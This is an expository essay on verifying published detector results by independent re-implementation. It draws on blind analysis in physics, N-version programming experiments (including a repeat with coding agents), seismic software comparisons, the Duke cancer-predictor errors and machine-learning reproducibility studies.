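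| Tolerance around 900 | Chance of a match if 900 is right | Chance of a match if 900 is a private error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 32% | 3% | 9.8 |
| ±10 | 92% | 14% | 6.6 |
| ±50 | nearly 100% | 67% | 1.5 |

A tolerance of 50 makes a match almost meaningless. A tolerance of 2 makes each match more convincing, but about two thirds of correct re-implementations would fail. The tolerance of 10 in the earlier protocol is a reasonable compromise here, although its 14% is well above the 5% in the worked case. Requiring the 10 false alarms to match as well would lower the 14%.

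Random seeds complicate the comparison. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and it determines such things as the initial weights and the order of the training items. Giving both programs the same seed usually doesn't make them comparable, because they use the random numbers in a different order or for different steps. A better test is to run each program several times and compare the averages and the spread. If the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of six flagged positives, a single run has a standard deviation of about 4.2 (six divided by the square root of two). The best of ten runs would be expected to exceed the average by about 1.5 times that, or between six and seven flagged positives. If the published figure comes from the best run only, a checker who reports an average could therefore sometimes miss the tolerance of 10 with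 a good program, and one who reports the best of many runs could match a figure that the method doesn't typically reach.

Two detectors can also have the same summary figure while disagreeing on many individual items. For example, two detectors might each catch 900 of 1,000 positives. If they miss the same 100, they agree on every positive. If they miss entirely different ones, they disagree on 200, or 20% of the positives. If their misses are statistically independent, they would disagree on about 180. Identical detection rates alone are therefore very weak evidence that two programs make the same decisions.

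Item-by-item comparison is therefore a much harder test. Skaer compared the positions of the dots in each picture, square by square, rather than counting them, and the identical arrangement made coincidence very implausible. For a detector, the equivalent is to compare the two programs' scores on every test item and look at the largest differences. Some items are hard for any detector, so two programs will share some misses even if they work differently. Those shared misses are weaker evidence than agreement on other items.

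How much disagreement to allow depends on how much the original program's results vary between training runs. If two runs disagree on 3% of the positives, a re-implementation that disagrees on 4% is probably fine. One that disagrees on 15% is probably a different detector, even if it catches exactly 900. This comparison requires the authors to release their scores for each item, ideally for several runs. It can't detect shared errors, since two programs can agree on every item and be wrong about the same mislabelled ones.

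### Working towards a known number

A programmer who knows the reported result can weaken the evidence without being dishonest. Suppose the paper reports that the detector catches 90% of positives, and the first version of the new program catches 84%. The programmer looks for a bug, finds one, and gets 87%. The paper is unclear about how to treat duplicate apps, so the programmer tries another reading, gets 90%, and stops looking. If the first version had caught 90%, the programmer would not have searched for bugs at all. Bugs that move the result away from the reported figure are therefore more likely to be fixed than bugs that move it closer.

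Trying several versions of the program raises the chance of a match when the published figure is wrong. If each version has a 5% chance of matching a wrong figure, and the versions are independent, ten versions have a 40% chance of producing at least one match and twenty have a 64% chance. If repeated attempts would always eventually match a correct figure, or one with a shared error, then in the worked case a match after ten attempts raises the probability of the measurement claim only from 0.80 to 0.86, and a match after twenty raises it only to 0.84. The match is no evidence if the programmer would have carried on until the numbers agreed, whether or not the published figure was correct.

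Physicists have long worried about the same habit. The lecture slides *Blind Analyses* quote a 1932 warning about refinements that shift results "in the desired direction", and describe how easily researchers can do this when they see the result while choosing which data to discard. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives a set of B meson lifetime measurements that may show the effect. Their average has a chi-squared of 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom. Chi-squared here is the sum of the measurements' squared distances from their average, in units of their stated errors, and should be about 13. A value as low as 4.5 would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. The physicists may simply have overestimated their errors, but adjusting their analyses until they agreed with earlier results would produce the same pattern.

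The usual safeguard is blind analysis, in which researchers don't see the answer until they have finished. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman) reports that the method has become widely used in those fields, and that there is at least circumstantial evidence that bias affected earlier measurements. Physicists blind their analyses in several ways, most of which would work for a detector.

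One safeguard is to hide the part of the data where the answer lies. Symmetry's *the facts and nothing but the facts* describes how researchers did this after the 2011 data from the Large Hadron Collider hinted at a new particle with a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts. They hid that region in the next batch of data. Freezing the code before opening the test set, as in the earlier protocol, has the same effect.

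A coordinator could also add the same secret constant to every detection rate the programmer sees during debugging, as the KTeV experiment did with its result. The programmer could still tell that a change had raised the rate by three points, but not whether it had brought the rate closer to the published figure.

Edge's *Blind Analysis* recounts how the gravitational-wave experiment LIGO tested its own analysts by periodically inserting fake signals into the data. The analysts went as far as preparing a publication before they learned whether a signal was real. A coordinator could similarly give some programmers a false target, say 86% instead of 90%. If their programs then scored 86%, that would be direct evidence that programmers can steer a re-implementation to the number they expect.

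Blinding creates a problem if the checker finds an obvious bug just after seeing the result. Leaving the bug in would mean publishing a figure the checker knows is wrong, but fixing it would mean changing the program while knowing the target. The checker can publish both figures, with the one from the frozen program first, and explain the correction in enough detail for readers to judge whether anyone would have made it without knowing the target.

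## Whether separately written programs make separate mistakes

The argument from coincidence assumes that separate programmers rarely make the same mistake. Software engineers began testing this assumption in the 1980s because some of them wanted to rely on it in aircraft and nuclear reactors. In N-version programming, a method that Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the 1970s, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and a voting program takes the majority output. If two versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, they will fail together on about 1 input in a million.

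Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes a related proposal for testing software. Because working out the correct output for thousands of test cases is laborious, some engineers suggested writing two versions of a program, running both on many inputs, and assuming that the output is correct wherever they agree. A checker makes the same inference from a matching re-implementation. Two earlier experiments had relied on this inference without checking the agreed outputs, so they could have missed any error that both versions shared.

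### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. It described a simplified anti-missile program that reads up to 100 radar echoes, tests them against 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The program was thus a small threat detector, although it used fixed rules and no training data.

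The students wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other, but they could consult any reference books. They sent questions by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone. Each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. The set was different for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

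The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a "gold" program, an older version that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's.

The programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. To test independence, Knight and Leveson took each program's own failure rate $p_i$ and calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same case:

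$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j).$$

If the programs failed independently, there would be about 126 joint failures in a million cases. There were actually 1,255, including two cases on which eight programs failed. The difference is 100.51 standard deviations (the z-statistic), and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The same counts can be read more favourably. When one program fails on an input, another program chosen at random also fails on it about 1.8% of the time. That is far above the average failure rate of 0.07%, but a second program would still have exposed about 98% of the failures. One program accounts for half of all the failures, mostly on inputs that the others got right. Without it, the rate of shared failure could rise from 1.8% to almost 4%.

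### Two shared mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the source code, and about half of them involved two or more programs.

Some conditions require comparing two angles. Four programmers compared their cosines instead, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic. But the programs had to use a supplied function that compares numbers with limited precision, and in borderline cases two angles can differ at that precision while their cosines do not. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times.

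Another condition is whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can check this from the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two lie in the same direction and 180 degrees if they lie on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this and another only 37 times, since the fault interacted with the rest of each program differently. The first program failed every time the second did.

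Knight and Leveson blamed the cosine fault on a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the other fault on an incomplete analysis of the geometry. They thought the specification caused neither. An earlier experiment had used a version of it, and they had rewritten it to remove the ambiguities found there. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which parts of the problem were hardest.

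Faults found in only one program tended to be more ordinary slips, such as forgetting to assign a value on one path through a function. Compilers and tests may catch most of these slips, so that a disproportionate share of the remaining faults reflect common misconceptions. If so, debugging two programs thoroughly makes both more reliable but also makes their remaining faults more alike.

### Criticisms and replies

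Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics' first complaint was that the programming process was casual and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before submitting them, and that the average failure rate of 0.0007 was much lower than any rate published for the critics' own experiments. This answers the charge of poor quality, but it leaves open whether professionals would share fewer mistakes, because all of these experiments used students. The only evidence on that point is an anecdote about one participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose faults caused failures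 that coincided with those of a student with none.

The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which leaves programmers less room to differ. The programs in both experiments were tiny by industrial standards, so neither experiment provides much evidence about large systems.

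The most important objection was that the UCLA study had found a different result. Of 82 faults removed from its six programs before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But the study reported no test of independence, and counting identical faults is not a substitute, because faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code can cause failures on the same inputs, as they sometimes did in the Knight–Leveson programs. Testing after acceptance found five more faults in the UCLA programs, two of which were identical. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that testing tends to miss shared faults.

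The best evidence in Knight and Leveson's favour is a later experiment led by NASA, in which four universities wrote 20 programs for a different problem, using a method closely related to UCLA's. Its researchers, who included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Joseph also argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of versions make similar errors, so it should not count as a failure when they produce different wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no output when one is required has failed under every definition they had seen, and that the extra versions are there to keep the service running despite faults. But some systems need only a warning. Their original paper mentions the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, which disconnects if its two programs differ by more than a set amount, because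 backup procedures still allow a safe landing. Someone checking a detector also needs only a warning, which two different wrong outputs are enough to give.

### Why programs fail together without contact

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how failures can coincide even if the programmers have no contact. They consider every program that competent programmers might write from a given specification. For each input $x$, $\theta(x)$ is the share of those programs that fail on it, which can be thought of as the input's difficulty.

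Now pick two programs at random, independently of each other. On any particular input, the chance that both fail is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs $X$ that the programs will meet in use gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathrm{E}[\theta(X)^2] = \big(\mathrm{E}[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\theta(X)].$$

The first term on the right is the value we would get if failures were independent, and the second is the variance in difficulty. A variance can't be negative, and this one is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. Independent programmers therefore write programs that fail independently only in that case.

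Suppose a program has to process 100,000 inputs. Every programmer handles 99,000 of them correctly, but 30% of programs fail on each of the other 1,000, which are awkward borderline cases. An average program then fails on 300 inputs, or 0.3%. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.9 inputs (0.3% of 300). They actually fail together on 90, because both have a 30% chance of failing on each of the 1,000 awkward inputs. The programmers never influenced each other, but a failure by one program is evidence that the input is awkward, which makes a failure by the other more likely.

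The Knight–Leveson programs fit this pattern. A random pair failed together on about 13 cases in a million, roughly 26 times the square of the average failure rate. The model doesn't explain why some inputs are harder, and it doesn't require the programs to contain the same fault. It also describes an average over all possible pairs, so two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs.

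Programs that rarely fail can still fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average on 2 inputs in 10,000, with difficulty concentrated on a few inputs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would reduce failures by more than five orders of magnitude, but with the assumed distribution of difficulty it reduces them by only about two. On inputs where most programs fail, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong, so agreement among more programs is no safeguard. This resembles the earlier case of jurors who all see the same misleading evidence, but the common cause here is the difficulty of the task.

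### Making programs differ on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that people write by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, because an input that is awkward for one algorithm may be easy for another. If the first program comes from method A and the second from method B,

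$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathrm{E}[\theta_A(X)]\,\mathrm{E}[\theta_B(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}[\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X)].$$

The covariance has replaced the variance, and a covariance can be negative. In the example with 100,000 inputs, suppose that method B also has 1,000 awkward inputs. If it shares all of them with method A, one program from each method will fail together on 90 inputs, as before. If it shares half, they fail together on 45. If it shares none, they never fail together, which is better than the 0.9 expected under independence. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* likewise concludes that forced diversity could in theory do better than independence.

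A checker therefore gains more from using a different algorithm than from adding a second programmer who works in the same way. For the straight-line condition, for instance, one program could use the angle between the points and the other the area of the triangle they form, which is zero when the points are in line. The area calculation has no separate 180-degree case that a programmer could forget. A checker can use a different algorithm only where the method's description leaves the choice open and both algorithms should give the same result.

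Separation is also harder to maintain than it looks. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the example of a team that finds an error in the specification, and managers who then send a correction to every team. The teams have still not spoken to each other, but they now share any mistake in the correction. An author's reply to a checker's question can have the same effect.

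### Programs written by coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents in place of students. The study combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) into 69 configurations, and gave each one the original specification word for word. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others failed to produce a usable program.

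Across a million new random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, 29 standard deviations above the roughly 115 expected if their failures were independent.

The most common mistake was in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. These are very different for a long, flat triangle. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program that makes this mistake will wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 8.

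Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for two other conditions, where the specification doesn't say how to measure an angle and the limited-precision comparison makes the result depend on the method chosen. Their explanation is less convincing for the circumcircle mistake, because the specification requires a check of whether the points fit inside a circle, and the programs checked something else. This mistake looks more like the gaps in knowledge of geometry that Knight and Leveson described.

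| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program, per million cases | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | about 115 |
| Cases on which six or more failed | 46 | at least 399 |
| Average failures of one program | 698 | 387 |
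| Average failures of a majority vote among three | 37 | 131 |

The ratio of observed to expected joint failures is lower for the agents, at 3.7 compared with about 10, but it understates how much their failures overlap because it counts a case once however many programs fail on it. In each of the three languages, two or more programs failed on 419 cases. Only 429 cases had joint failures overall, so on at least 399 of them, two or more programs failed in every language, or at least six programs in total. Changing the language did little to prevent shared mistakes. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that each failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

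The student programs' failures rarely overlapped so closely, and voting helped them more. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated from the 1986 data that a majority vote among three programs failed about 19 times less often than a single program. Voting reduced the agents' failures about threefold, from 387 to 131, and more than half of the 387 came from the worst program. If the agents' failures had been independent, a vote among three would have failed about 0.3 times in a million. Voting still helped, since 68% of the possible trios had no failures, compared with 56% of the individual programs.

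It is hard to predict how much voting will help on a new problem. In the data from the NASA-led experiment, Littlewood and his co-authors found that voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on which sensor faults the researchers simulated.

One programming problem, especially one that has been public for 40 years, is a narrow basis for conclusions about coding agents. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the rest on a larger set of tests that included extreme inputs. On ordinary inputs, two thirds of the pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, and on extreme inputs 72% did.

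The study also measured how much of the possible gain from voting was achieved. Suppose that single programs solve 88% of problems completely, and that a vote among three would solve 98% if failures were independent. If the vote solves 93%, it has achieved half of the possible gain. Votes among three programs achieved 0.43 of the possible gain, and votes among five achieved 0.44. When all the programs came from the same model, these figures fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Using different programming languages helped a little, and using different prompts hardly helped at all, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. No combination of models did better than the best single model.

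Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. On one problem about connected regions in a grid, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most had the same fault. They relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored its layout. A checker might well have mistaken the 16 patterns for 16 separate errors.

Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that the models found very easy or very hard, and did not test the largest models available. Stronger models might make so few mistakes that the overlap matters less. In the repetition of the Knight–Leveson experiment, for example, none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed. On the contest problems, stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. A detector's developers and its checkers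 may now use the same model to write their code, and agreement between the two programs is then weakest as evidence.

### What carries over to detectors

In these experiments, a program fails when its output differs from what the specification requires. For a detector, this means giving an item a score that the described method would not give. If the published method, correctly programmed, would miss a piece of malware, a re-implementation should miss it too, and that miss does not count as a failure.

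The experiments counted failures on each input, while a reported performance is a total over the whole test set. The average student program failed on 0.07% of inputs. At that rate, a faulty detector would get at most one or two of the running example's 2,000 items wrong, well within the tolerance of ten flagged positives. The cosine fault would probably affect none. Two detectors could therefore each have several errors that the other doesn't share and still match.

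Such errors weaken the computation claim only slightly, since the published number is still nearly right. They could matter a lot when the detector is in use, because someone trying to hide malware can look for the rare inputs that a program handles badly.

Only a larger error could turn a true rate of 84% into a published 90%. The experiments provide little evidence about how often programmers share errors of that size, because a fault that affected 6% of inputs would almost certainly have failed the 200 acceptance tests. Detectors have no equivalent test, since nobody has a list of the correct scores. Their descriptions are also usually less complete than a specification that an earlier experiment had already debugged, which leaves more gaps for programmers to fill using the same habits. The worked calculation uses a 5% chance that a re-implementation will match a figure caused by a private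 error, and that number is still a guess.

Two programs can also make the same mistake and get different totals. The two that forgot the 180-degree case failed 231 and 37 times. In a detector, a mismatch like this could lead the checker to the fault. It seems less likely to appear between agents' programs, since so many of them failed on identical inputs and would therefore have identical totals. A yes/no decision can be wrong in only one way, so two programs that both get an item wrong always agree on it. Their scores may still differ, which is another reason to compare scores item by item.

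Comparing scores doesn't require labels, so a checker with access to both programs' outputs can also compare them on apps outside the test set. Both programs could score 100,000 unlabelled apps, plus edge cases such as empty files, exact duplicates and apps that score right at the threshold. A fault that affects 1 app in 10,000 would probably cause about ten disagreements if only one program had it. If both programs give the same wrong score, the checker will find the fault only by working out the correct score another way, such as by hand for a few of the edge cases.

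## What a mismatch reveals, and why it may mislead

When a re-implementation gives a different number from the published one, the two programs or their data differ in some way, and a checker can look for the difference. Such searches have found serious errors in software that people relied on. In other cases, the error was in the new program, or neither program had one.

### Nine packages and one seismic survey

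Oil companies map the rock under the sea by recording echoes and processing the recordings with a long series of mathematical operations. By 1990, rival firms had each written their own software for this in strict confidence, though largely from the same published algorithms. In *The T-Experiments*, Hatton (1997) describes using this software to compare independent implementations. In his T2 experiment, nine commercial packages processed the same data, following a 46-page document that fixed the order of the steps and the value of every parameter. He compared the results after each of 14 published steps.

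The first step only reads the data from tape and changes their format. Apart from subtle errors in two packages, which the developers later confirmed, the nine packages agreed after this step to about 0.001%, as closely as the arithmetic allows. By the fourth comparison point they differed by around 8%, and between the sixth and the tenth by 30% to 100%. A step that condenses the data then cut the spread to about 20%, but it was back at about 100% when the picture was ready for a geologist, so agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one. Geologists found the nine pictures different but equally plausible, and Hatton thought the differences large enough to put a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place.

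Different computers don't explain the disagreement, because a single package's results still matched to four figures when it was moved between machines. The most visible faults were shifts of one or two positions along the time axis, which typically arise when one part of a program counts from 0 and another from 1. Hatton corrected for these shifts before calculating the differences, so the percentages would otherwise have been worse. He reported several other discrepancies to the developers, who found a fault in each case and removed the discrepancy by correcting it. These faults had survived for some time at companies with written testing policies. Hatton blames software faults for the disagreement as a whole, which goes somewhat beyond the handful of cases he traced.

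The packages disagreed two to seven times more on another 20 steps, where each firm had its own variant of the method. An unclear specification therefore adds to the disagreement that programming faults cause. It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021) reprints the abstract of an earlier account of T2, in which disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. If that rate applies to detectors at all, a checker might expect smaller differences, because many detectors need far fewer than 4,000 lines of new code.

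One package did poorly throughout, but which package differed most from the others varied from step to step. Comparing two packages only at the end would have shown that they disagreed, but not which one to trust.

### One set of scores, several areas

Programs can differ even in the last step, where they turn scores into a metric. When positives are rare, researchers often report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall across all thresholds. A detector's scores determine only certain points on this curve, and software packages differ in how they join the points, so the same scores can give different areas.

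Ten popular packages, used in more than 3,000 published studies in total, gave six different values for the area under the precision-recall curve of the same immune-cell classifier, ranging from 0.416 to 0.684. Most of the packages gave identical values for the area under the ROC curve. In a contest to predict a pregnancy complication, one of the 13 teams ranked first with some packages and last with others. Some of the packages also had bugs.

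Suppose the detector in the running example outputs only "yes" or "no". Its precision-recall curve then has one real point, at 90% recall and 98.9% precision, and an endpoint where the detector flags everything. One common rule draws steps between the points and gives an area of 0.940. Another draws straight lines, starting from an assumed precision of 100% at zero recall, and gives 0.970. For the million items in use, where precision is 8.3%, the same rules give 0.07 and 0.49.

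A checker who got 0.07 where the paper reported 0.49 might spend weeks looking for a bug in the detector. Running both sets of scores through the same package would show within minutes that the gap came from how the area under the precision-recall curve was calculated. Joining the curve's points with straight lines is known to exaggerate the area, so the higher figure deserves less trust, but the original detector may still have been programmed correctly.

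### Shifted rows and reversed labels

In 2006 a team at Duke University led by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins reported that it could predict which cancer drugs would work for a patient. Each predictor is a detector that scores a tumour by the activity of certain genes and flags it as sensitive to a drug. To build one, the team compared laboratory cell lines that were sensitive to the drug with others that resisted it, picked the genes whose activity differed most, and trained a model on them. By 2009 doctors were using these predictors to assign patients in clinical trials to treatments.

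Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, describe their attempts to rebuild several of the Duke team's chemosensitivity predictors. They used the team's released software for part of the work, so this was not a clean-room check. The published descriptions were too incomplete for one anyway, and Baggerly and Coombes spent much of their effort inferring what the team had done.

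The published genes for the drug cisplatin did not separate sensitive cell lines from resistant ones. Baggerly and Coombes had seen gene lists from this team slip by one row before, so they replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the data table. The two groups then separated clearly. Once they also worked out which cell lines the team had used, the software reproduced the published picture of gene activity exactly, and 41 of the 45 genes matched. The original paper had singled out the other four as biological support for the predictor, but two of them were not on the chips that supplied the data.

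Baggerly and Coombes found worse problems elsewhere. For the drug pemetrexed, the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were swapped, so the predictor would have favoured the drug for the patients least likely to benefit. The test data for doxorubicin listed 122 samples, but only 84 were distinct, and one sample appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. For cyclophosphamide, the published AUC was 0.943, but the closest version they could build reached only 0.348, which is worse than guessing. Reversing its scores would only raise the AUC to 0.652, so swapped labels alone can't explain the gap.

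The evidence about cisplatin is much stronger than the evidence about cyclophosphamide. The failure to reproduce the cisplatin result could have come from an error on either side. But Baggerly and Coombes then made the suspected mistake on purpose and reproduced the published figure exactly, and it is very hard to see how a bug of their own could have done that. For cyclophosphamide they had only a mismatch, and their version was an approximation.

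Potti and Nevins had answered an earlier critique by calling their approach "reproducible and robust". Baggerly and Coombes followed the method without the errors and did no better than chance. The trials went ahead anyway, and Baggerly and Coombes described the dispute as an impasse. Duke ended the trials in 2010, and the 2006 paper was retracted by its authors the following year.

### How often re-implementation fails

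How much a mismatch counts against a published figure depends on how often checkers fail to match correct figures. Nobody has measured that rate, but several studies have measured the failure rate for correct and incorrect papers combined.

Raff (2019) made the attempt on 255 papers mentioned earlier alone, and describes it in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*. He excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he managed to reproduce it, and normally counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

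Raff wrote to authors about 50 of the papers he tried to reproduce. He reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied and only one of the 24 whose authors did not. The 84% that Gundersen and colleagues cite is the success rate for the 26 papers with replies. He reproduced 46% of all 50, compared with 68% of the papers he did not ask about, which suggests that he wrote mainly when he was stuck. The replies probably helped, but authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers.

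He rarely suspected that a result he couldn't reproduce was false. He hadn't recorded why his attempts failed at the time, but from memory he blamed ambiguous notation, missing steps, equations whose derivatives he had to work out himself, and unstated settings. His longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off, and would have looked like a failure for nearly all of that time.

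Gundersen and colleagues succeeded only a third of the time without the authors' code, and found that problems with the data best predicted failure. They failed with all five papers whose dataset differed from the version online, and with all four that didn't describe how the data was split.

Detectors present similar difficulties. Daoudi, Allix, Bissyandé and Klein (2021), in *Lessons Learnt on Reproducibility in Machine Learning Based Android Malware Detection*, tried to fully reproduce five published detectors and found that finishing a working version can require guesswork. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) also lists poor reproducibility among the field's main problems.

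In *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*, Duan (2025) reviewed seven papers on detecting generated images and other people's comments on reproducing them. Four papers had mismatches. Discussion with the original authors explained or fixed three, and the fourth remained unresolved. Five of the seven papers came with complete, usable code, and Duan's own experiment also used the authors' code, so these mismatches arose under easier conditions than in a clean-room check.

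These rates matter for the earlier worked calculation, which started with an 80% chance that the measurement claim was correct and a 12% chance of a private error. Now suppose the first re-implementation doesn't match.

| Chance of matching a correct figure | Claim correct after a mismatch | Private error after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, as in the earlier calculation | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 0.635, Raff's overall success rate | 0.67 | 0.26 |
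| 0.33, the rate of Gundersen and colleagues for papers with data only | 0.76 | 0.16 |

The last two rows are only a rough guide, because some of the papers behind those rates were presumably wrong and the checkers did not use a fixed numerical tolerance, but the overall pattern is clear. If the description is precise and the checker competent, a mismatch leaves the claim about as likely to be false as true. If two thirds of correct papers would fail the same test, a mismatch barely changes the probability that the claim is false. A vague description therefore makes a mismatch much weaker evidence against the claim, though it hardly weakens a match as evidence for it.

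### Causes that leave the published figure intact

#### Missing details

A single unreported step can be enough to cause a mismatch. Duan trained a detector to recognise the output of one image generator, and it caught 99.3% of generated images. When the images were compressed as JPEGs, a standard way to make image files smaller, it caught 3.2%. If a paper doesn't say whether its images were compressed, two people who follow it faithfully could get nearly opposite results. In one mismatch Duan describes, the people reproducing the work had prepared the images differently from the original authors. Their results agreed with the original ones once they corrected this.

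#### Tuning

Detectors have settings that training does not fix, such as how fast the weights change. Authors who tried hundreds of combinations will usually report a better figure than a checker who accepts a library's defaults, and the gap then reflects tuning effort more than error. But if the authors chose their settings by looking at the test set, their figure is too high, and a checker who tunes only on validation data should get a lower one. Missing settings do not always prevent reproduction. Of the six papers where Gundersen and colleagues found some missing, only about a third failed to reproduce.

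#### Random seeds

Checkers can easily overuse seeds as a convenient explanation for a mismatch. With the earlier standard deviation of six flagged positives, seeds could easily explain a count of 893 instead of 900, but not 840, which is ten standard deviations away. Gundersen's team at least partly reproduced all four of the papers it attempted that did not specify seeds.

#### Faults in the new code

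A mismatch may mean only that the checker made a mistake. Gundersen's team acknowledges in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* that its own programs may contain bugs. The most detailed evidence on such faults comes from GRU4Rec, a program that recommends the next item to someone browsing a website. It ranks items rather than flagging them as a detector does, but it raises the same problems of implementation. Hidasi and Czapp (2023) compared six third-party versions with the official one in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility*.

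The version in a popular Microsoft collection was a different algorithm under the same name. The other five had the right overall structure, but none had all the features. Four of them contained a fair number of bugs, and the fifth would not run until someone corrected a typo. Some bugs were easy to overlook. One setting controls dropout, which switches off a random share of the network at each training step. In the paper, the number is the share to switch off, but in some code it was the share to keep. A user who copied a value of 0.2 from the paper would therefore switch off 80% of the network instead of 20%.

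Hidasi wrote GRU4Rec and has an interest in defending it, but all the code is public, so anyone can check the comparison. None of this was clean-room work, because the programmers could consult the official code, and one of them began from a copy of it. Someone working only from the paper would have had less information.

All five versions lacked an option to use the same numerical description of an item for input and output, although the method's 2017 paper had pointed out its value on some datasets. They also lacked a refinement of one training procedure, because the ready-made procedures in the two standard libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow, don't include it. So if five new programs match one another and differ from the original, the original may still be the correct one.

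### When neither program is wrong

Two programs can also disagree even when neither contains a mistake. Susan Brilliant, John Knight and Nancy Leveson called this the consistent comparison problem in 1989. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order of operations can change the last digit of a result.

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of three features, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and flags an app if the sum is greater than 0.6. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding the weights in that order gives 0.6000000000000001, so a program that does this flags the app. Adding them in reverse order gives 0.6, so a program that does that passes it. The description of the method almost certainly doesn't specify the order.

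Rounding both sums to three decimal places would fix this example, but the programs could still disagree on other inputs. Two scores just below and just above 0.6005 would round to 0.600 and 0.601, however close together they were. Unless the programs exchange intermediate results, no rounding rule can guarantee that they always make the same decision.

This will usually affect very few items if the scores are finely graded, but it can matter more if they take only a few values. If 40 of the malicious apps have exactly those three features, all 40 go from flagged to unflagged, and the number of flagged positives drops from 900 to 860, far outside the tolerance of ten. A near-tie during training can change the results even more. A decision tree sorts items through a series of yes/no questions, and the last digit might determine which question comes first. Everything below that point would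 then differ.

### The experimenters' regress

Suppose a checker has ruled out all these causes as far as possible, and the new program still catches 84% of positives instead of the reported 90%. The checker can't use the natural test of a re-implementation, whether it gives the right number, because the two sides dispute what that number is.

The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. His main example, in *Changing Order* (1985), was the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built similar instruments and found nothing. To know whether these instruments were good enough, physicists had to know whether there were waves to detect, but finding that out required a good instrument. Collins concluded that experiments alone could not break the circle, and that physicists settled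 the matter partly by judging people and their skill.

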